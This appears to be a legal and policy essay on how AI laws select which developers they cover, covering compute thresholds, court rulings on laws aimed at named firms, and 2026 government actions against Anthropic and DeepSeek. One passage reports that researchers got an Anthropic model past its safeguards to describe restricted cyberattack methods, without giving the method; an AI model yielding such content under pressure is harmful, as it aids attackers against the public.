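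The office would act too slowly if it waited for the two-year review. Over two years, at the central rates, the largest training run would grow 25-fold and the compute needed for a given ability would fall eightfold. The bill does allow earlier reviews. Its 180-day delay is odd, because advance notice mainly helps companies prepare for new duties, and raising the threshold can only remove duties.

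The bill's revenue and spending tests already protect small developers from the heavier duties, which weakens the strongest argument against lowering the compute threshold, that it would burden them. Congress could let the office lower the threshold for large developers only, by no more than a factor of ten, after publishing evidence that models between the old and new thresholds were dangerous. Small firms would keep the certainty of a fixed threshold, and the law could cover a rich company whose dangerous model was efficient enough to fall below the current one.

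### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A legislature could also define the threshold relative to the leading models, so that it moves without anyone revising it. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold at a tenth of the compute of the largest model at any given time. This would keep the number of covered developers fairly steady and remove most of the lobbying over the threshold. It would also fit the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which already refers to the most advanced models.

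The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar mechanism for its threshold of 45 million users, which is about a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust the threshold if the population changes by at least 5 percent. This works because statisticians count the population and no platform controls it.

If a threshold is tied to the largest AI training run, a single company can move it. Before February 2025 the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25, so a one-tenth rule would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24. When xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, the threshold would have risen about ninefold. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral's largest model would all have dropped out of coverage without becoming any safer, because a competitor released a larger model.

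The leading developers also keep their compute secret. Under this rule a company couldn't work out whether the law covered it without knowing a rival's confidential figure, and a developer that overstated its compute could exempt others. A regulator could solve most of these problems by collecting the figures privately and publishing one number each January, to apply from July. Companies would have six months' notice, and a new release would no longer change anyone's duties overnight.

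A moving threshold makes most sense for duties that deal with the unknown, such as testing a new model for abilities that no earlier model had. It is much less suitable for known dangers, because a model that can help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack can still do so after better models appear, unless defences have improved. A law could therefore let the testing threshold rise with the frontier but keep security and accident-reporting duties for any model that has shown a dangerous ability, until its developer can show that the danger has passed.

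## Court rulings on laws aimed at a few firms or at one

Legislators who can't find a numerical threshold that stays accurate could name the companies they want to regulate. American courts usually allow this. When courts strike down a law aimed at one firm, they do so mostly because it punishes the firm or burdens its speech. A law with a numerical threshold can fail for the same reasons.

### Bills of attainder

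The US Constitution bans bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that cut off the salaries of three named government employees whom some members of Congress suspected of subversion. The Court held that the ban also covers laws aimed at "easily ascertainable members of a group", so drafters can't avoid it by replacing a name with a description. The 1986 tax rule that identified Phillips Petroleum by its date of incorporation could have been challenged on this ground if it had punished the company instead of benefiting it.

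Naming someone is not enough, though. After Richard Nixon resigned as president in 1974, he agreed with a federal agency to store about 42 million pages of papers and 880 tapes near his home in California. Neither side could open them without the other's consent, and the agreement allowed for the eventual destruction of the tapes. Congress then passed an act that named Nixon and ordered the agency to take custody of everything. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) upheld the act by seven votes to two. To decide whether a law punishes, the justices looked at three things:

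- whether the burden resembles traditional punishments, such as prison, confiscation or exclusion from a profession
- whether it reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment
- whether the record shows that legislators meant to punish

The U.S. Supreme Court found that keeping historical records and evidence safe was a good enough purpose for a law covering only Nixon's papers. Other recent presidents' papers were already in public libraries and Nixon's were in danger, so he was "a legitimate class of one". The Court added that the ban on bills of attainder doesn't limit Congress to "legislating for the universe, or legislating only benefits, or not legislating at all".

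Courts have used the same reasoning to uphold laws against named technology companies. In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, fearing that Russia could use them to spy. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the ban in 2018 as a way to protect the government's computers. In 2020 a federal judge in Texas upheld a law that barred agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, or contracting with firms that relied on it. Huawei could still sell to other customers, and companies have no right to government contracts.

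The 2024 TikTok law went much further. It named TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, and barred app stores from carrying the app unless ByteDance sold it. The D.C. Circuit held that the law wasn't punishment either, because ByteDance could sell the business and Congress was trying to end Chinese control of it.

Companies sometimes win these cases. In 2000 New York passed a law that named the utility Consolidated Edison and barred it from charging customers for the costs of a shutdown at its nuclear plant. The legislature declared that the company had failed to take reasonable care. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck the law down as a bill of attainder, because the legislature had judged the company's past conduct and made it bear the costs.

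Courts would almost certainly uphold a law requiring OpenAI and Anthropic, by name, to publish safety frameworks, because publishing a document is not a punishment. They would be much more likely to strike down a law that barred one of the companies from selling models because of a past accident.

Judges also consider whether the people or companies a law targets can leave the group it covers. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld a law denying student aid to men who hadn't registered for the draft, partly because they could still register and receive the aid. By this reasoning, a law is more likely to survive a challenge if its targets can leave the group. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on a training run, which a company can't undo, but this probably doesn't matter because the law's duties are so far from punishment.

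### Newspapers, cable companies and TikTok

Courts are more suspicious when a law singles out a few speakers. In 1934 Louisiana put a 2 percent tax on the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The tax applied to thirteen papers, and all but one opposed Huey Long, the senator who dominated the state's politics. Long helped distribute a circular to legislators that described it as "a tax on lying". In *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the tax as a device to limit circulation and found its form suspicious in itself. The cutoff was a round number that any newspaper could reach by growing, much like the thresholds in AI laws.

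Minnesota charged newspapers a 4 percent tax on paper and ink, and in 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth that each publisher used in a year. The exemption saved a publisher at most $4,000 a year, but it left only 11 publishers, producing 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers, owing any tax. One company, the Minneapolis Star and Tribune, paid about two thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983 without finding any bad motive. Minnesota said it was helping small papers, but the justices thought the tax had begun to resemble "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers".

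In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a sales tax that covered general magazines but exempted newspapers and religious, professional, trade and sports journals. Only a few magazines had to pay, and officials had to read a magazine to find out whether it owed the tax.

The government ultimately won the *Turner Broadcasting* cases. Congress had required cable companies to carry local television stations, and the companies objected that it was singling them out. In 1994 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In 1997 it upheld the rule 5–4. A cable operator controlled the wire into the home and could shut a station out, so there was a reason to treat it differently. The rule also covered almost every cable system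 in the country.

ByteDance relied on the newspaper cases in *TikTok v. Garland*, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it in January 2025. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. The justices thought that TikTok's collection of data on about 170 million Americans and its exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently. They warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

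A state can therefore single out a few speakers if it can show that they share a feature relevant to the law's purpose. Minnesota could not, because large newspapers differed from small ones only in how much paper and ink they used.

### What the speech cases imply for AI disclosure

A law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts choose between. Strict scrutiny is the usual starting point for compelled speech, and laws rarely survive it. Courts apply the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* to commercial speech. The test from *Zauderer* is the easiest for a law to pass and applies to disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", but judges disagree about how far it extends.

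The main AI test case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction in March 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech but applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the one that is easier for the state to meet, and said xAI might still win later. The case is now on appeal. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315.

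The case over AB 2013 won't settle whether a state may put disclosure duties on a handful of firms, because that law has no revenue threshold. Nobody seems to have sued over SB 53 or RAISE. If a large developer did, it would probably cite the Minnesota case, because California's $500 million revenue test also exempts smaller firms and leaves a few big ones with the heaviest duties. It could also cite the California legislature's finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

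California could defend its compute threshold as a rough guide to capability, but its revenue threshold is much less closely linked to the risk. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests are linked to it a bit more closely. However, the newspaper cases were about taxes on the press, and a court may well decide that they don't apply to safety reports from software companies. California also places some duties on smaller frontier developers, whereas small newspapers in Minnesota owed no tax.

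The content of the required reports may matter more than which companies must write them. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a law requiring online services to report on risks to children, because it made companies give opinions about harmful content. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York will require every frontier developer to publish plain facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Only large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The duties that fall on the fewest firms therefore look most like compelled opinion. The state can reply that each company writes its own framework, and that the same appeals court has suggested a law may require companies to publish their existing policies.

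An enforcement case could bring these arguments to court sooner. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). If the state relies on SB 53 in that case, OpenAI could challenge the law in its defence.

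### Equal treatment and special laws

A company that complains only of unequal treatment will usually lose. Courts apply rational-basis review to most economic laws, so a law survives if a judge can think of any reasonable purpose for it, even one the legislature never considered. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a dispute over which cable systems needed a local franchise, the Supreme Court called the exact place where a legislature draws such a line "virtually unreviewable". California would only have to suggest that smaller firms would struggle with the cost of complying, without explaining why it picked $500 million over $400 million.

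A law that exempts a company by name can survive a court challenge. In 1957 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that exempted American Express, by name, from licensing rules for companies selling money orders. The Court overruled that decision in 1976, when it upheld a New Orleans ban on pushcart food sellers in the French Quarter. The city had exempted sellers who had worked there for at least eight years, and only two qualified. New York's named exemption for the Empire AI consortium is probably safe under the 1976 ruling.

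In 2016 the Court upheld a law that applied to a single pending lawsuit, which the law identified by docket number. Congress passed it so that victims of terrorism could collect about $1.75 billion from Iran's central bank. The Court called the assumption that laws must be general "flawed". *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality* criticises the ruling.

The main exception is the "class of one" claim. Grace Olech asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her home to the water supply. The village wanted a 33-foot strip of her land for access, although it had asked other owners for 15 feet. She said it was angry about an earlier lawsuit. In 2000 the Supreme Court let her case go ahead. A claimant has to show that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in the same position without a rational reason. This is hard for an AI developer to show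 because few companies are in the same position, and a government lawyer can nearly always find some difference in their products or records.

Most state constitutions also restrict special laws, which are written for one person, company or place. State courts apply these restrictions with varying strictness, and some courts ask whether others can join the class later. In 2010 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down a school law whose criteria only one district could realistically meet. California's constitution forbids a special law where a general one could apply, but the state's courts accept most reasonable classifications. SB 53 and RAISE should pass such tests because any developer can grow into the class. A law limited to developers that had passed 10^26 training operations by 1 January 2026 would be more vulnerable because no other developer could join the class.

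Maryland's 2006 health-care law had a general threshold too. It required private employers with at least 10,000 workers in the state to spend 8 percent of their wage bill on health care or pay the difference to the state. Four employers were large enough:

| Employer | Why the law had little effect on it, if any |
|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins University | It was a non-profit, with a lower requirement of 6 percent, which it met |
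| Giant Food | This unionised supermarket chain already spent more than 8 percent |
| Northrop Grumman | Legislators let employers leave higher wages out of the calculation, which spared it |
| Walmart | None: it had about 16,000 workers in the state and would have had to spend more or pay |

A federal appeals court recognised in 2007 that legislators had written the spending rule for Walmart, but this strong evidence of tailoring did not decide the case. The court struck the law down because ERISA, a federal statute on employee benefits, overrode it. The trial judge had already rejected the claim of unequal treatment.

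State AI laws could fail in the same way. DWT notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws he considers too burdensome, and that RAISE and SB 53 could be prime targets. The FRONTIER Act would also override both laws, regardless of what could be proved about the $500 million threshold.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most aggressive AI rules that name specific actors have so far come from the executive branch. Courts apply the ban on bills of attainder to legislatures, so a company that an agency singles out has to rely on other protections, mainly free speech, due process and the limits of the statute the agency used.

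American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War), ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

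After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology. Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). But government lawyers later told a court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

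The government argued that it couldn't depend on a supplier that reserved a say over military operations. In a memorandum, Emil Michael, a senior official, cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and an occasion when one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Thayer (2026) gave the most reasonable version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it.

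Anthropic replied that it could not switch Claude off or alter it once the department was using it. Its restrictions were only contract terms, and it could not directly see how the military used the model. The department had also given the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while the restrictions were in place.

Hegseth had made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), finding that officials had wanted to make a public example of it for criticising the government. A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes that ruling in detail.

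| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a military procurement law | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against protected criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
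| Notice | Officials should have given it first | Later notice and a chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The two rulings conflict less than they seem. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, and Lin agreed that the department may choose its own suppliers. The courts did disagree about why the government acted, and Lin had the better evidence. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, the department had threatened to treat it as essential to national security, and it kept negotiating with the company afterwards. The department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

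The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could apply to nearly any AI developer. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to prevent some military uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court accepted that Anthropic had no "kill switch", but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Every AI developer does the same with its own models, so the official who picks the target has most of the power.

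Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. Trade groups seem to have shared her concern. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had opposed SB 53, joined a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

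On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

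### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the order covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

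The government acted because it believed users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which both competes with Anthropic and has invested in it, had gotten one of Anthropic's models to describe restricted cyberattack methods. David Sacks said officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when the company refused, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*.

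Anthropic called the weakness narrow. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the same capability was "widely available from other models (including OpenAI’s GPT-5.5)". It also points out that the company, which was preparing to sell shares, had a strong interest in playing the problem down. But officials could test the claim about GPT-5.5. If it was true, the order was badly under-inclusive, because people who wanted help with a cyberattack could have used OpenAI's model instead.

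Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics, so outsiders couldn't judge whether officials had compared the models. The same department's 2022 chip controls also began with letters to individual companies, but within weeks they applied to every manufacturer. In June 2026 the White House and Anthropic reportedly started drafting a joint framework for such decisions within a week. The department later eased the order.

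One problem with the government writing a framework with a single company, Anthropic, is that it would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, which were not reported to have taken part in the discussions.

### Measures that name DeepSeek

In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. In Congress, Representatives Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would do the same for federal agencies. The annual defence act for 2026 bans certain AI from the Pentagon's systems. The ban names DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, but also covers AI from other companies in China and a few other countries.

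Supporters worry mainly that the app sends users' data to China, where the government can demand it. That is a good reason to keep the app off officials' phones but a weaker reason to ban the models, which anyone can download and run on American computers without sending data anywhere. A ban that mentions only "DeepSeek" can leave agencies unsure whether it covers a version modified and hosted by an American company.

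Under the Kaspersky and Huawei rulings, courts would almost certainly uphold bans limited to government systems. Such bans are less convincing as policy when they name only one company, because a rule against DeepSeek alone doesn't cover Moonshot's Kimi K2 or Z.ai's models, which raise much the same concerns.

Another bill from 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have a federal council keep a list of AI products from hostile countries and would ban agencies from using them. A company could get its products off the list by showing that no such country controlled it.

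### Whether a law should name its targets

Naming has real advantages. With so few developers at the frontier, legislators could list them more accurately than any number in the current laws selects them. DeepSeek-V3 falls below every compute threshold, but it could not fall outside a law that named DeepSeek. No redesign would have helped Nvidia if the export rule had simply restricted its sales by name. (A named company can still reorganise or sell a unit, which is why such laws usually cover affiliates and successors.)

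Naming a company in a law is also more honest than describing it indirectly. Florida described Disney by the size of its theme park, and French deputies argued about which threshold would spare Leboncoin. If both legislatures had named the companies, voters could have seen the favour without following the debates.

A list of named companies goes out of date even faster than a compute threshold. Legislators who listed the leading developers in October 2023 would probably have included Inflection, which soon stopped competing at the frontier, and left out xAI, which hadn't yet released a model. A compute threshold would have covered xAI's Grok-3 in 2025 without a new vote.

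Naming companies also makes favouritism and retaliation easier. An official who wants to hurt a critic need only add its name, while a threshold written for that purpose usually catches other companies that will object. That protection is imperfect, since Huey Long retaliated using a circulation threshold and Florida punished Disney by deleting an exemption. But Louisiana had to tax 13 newspapers to reach the ones Long disliked, and nine publishers sued together. Anthropic, by contrast, was the only target in March and again in June.

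A general threshold is better for permanent duties such as publishing a safety framework. Naming a company makes more sense when the danger comes from something specific to that company, such as who controls it, and officials can prove this. The TikTok law fits that description reasonably well, but the Pentagon's designation fits it poorly because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models and relied on its distrust of the company.

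### Designation with reasons, appeal and expiry

A regulator that can designate individual companies using published criteria could cover the efficient developers that thresholds miss, without a fixed list in a statute. The TikTok law lets the president designate other apps controlled from a hostile country if their owner has more than a million monthly users, but only after public notice and a report to Congress. Under Europe's Digital Markets Act, companies can contest a designation, as ByteDance did without success, and the European Commission must review each designation at least every three years.

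The 2026 actions against Anthropic are a useful test of which safeguards matter.

Published reasons would have helped most. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Lin reviewed. A regulator should have to explain why it designated one company and not others with similar models. This requirement would have forced the Commerce Department to address the claim about GPT-5.5 in June, and it would give courts stated reasons to examine in a class-of-one case.

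A right of appeal protects a company much less if the court takes months to rule. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It ruled on 25 September, 23 days after that deadline.

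The designation also has no expiry date. If it lapsed after two years unless the regulator renewed it with fresh evidence, a company would not stay on the list by default. Emergency orders need a much shorter limit. Under a 14-day rule, the June order would have ended on 26 June unless the department had published its reasons.

These safeguards slow designation. The European Commission took about ten months to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI reported enough users to qualify. A regulator that must meet too many requirements may never act, so designation works better as an addition to a threshold than as a replacement for it.

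Procedures can also fail when officials ignore them. The 2018 law already required advance notice except in urgent cases. Anthropic argued that nothing was urgent, but the D.C. Circuit said any error was harmless because the company got to respond later. Congress could prevent that by amending the statute so that a designation issued without proper notice lapses automatically.
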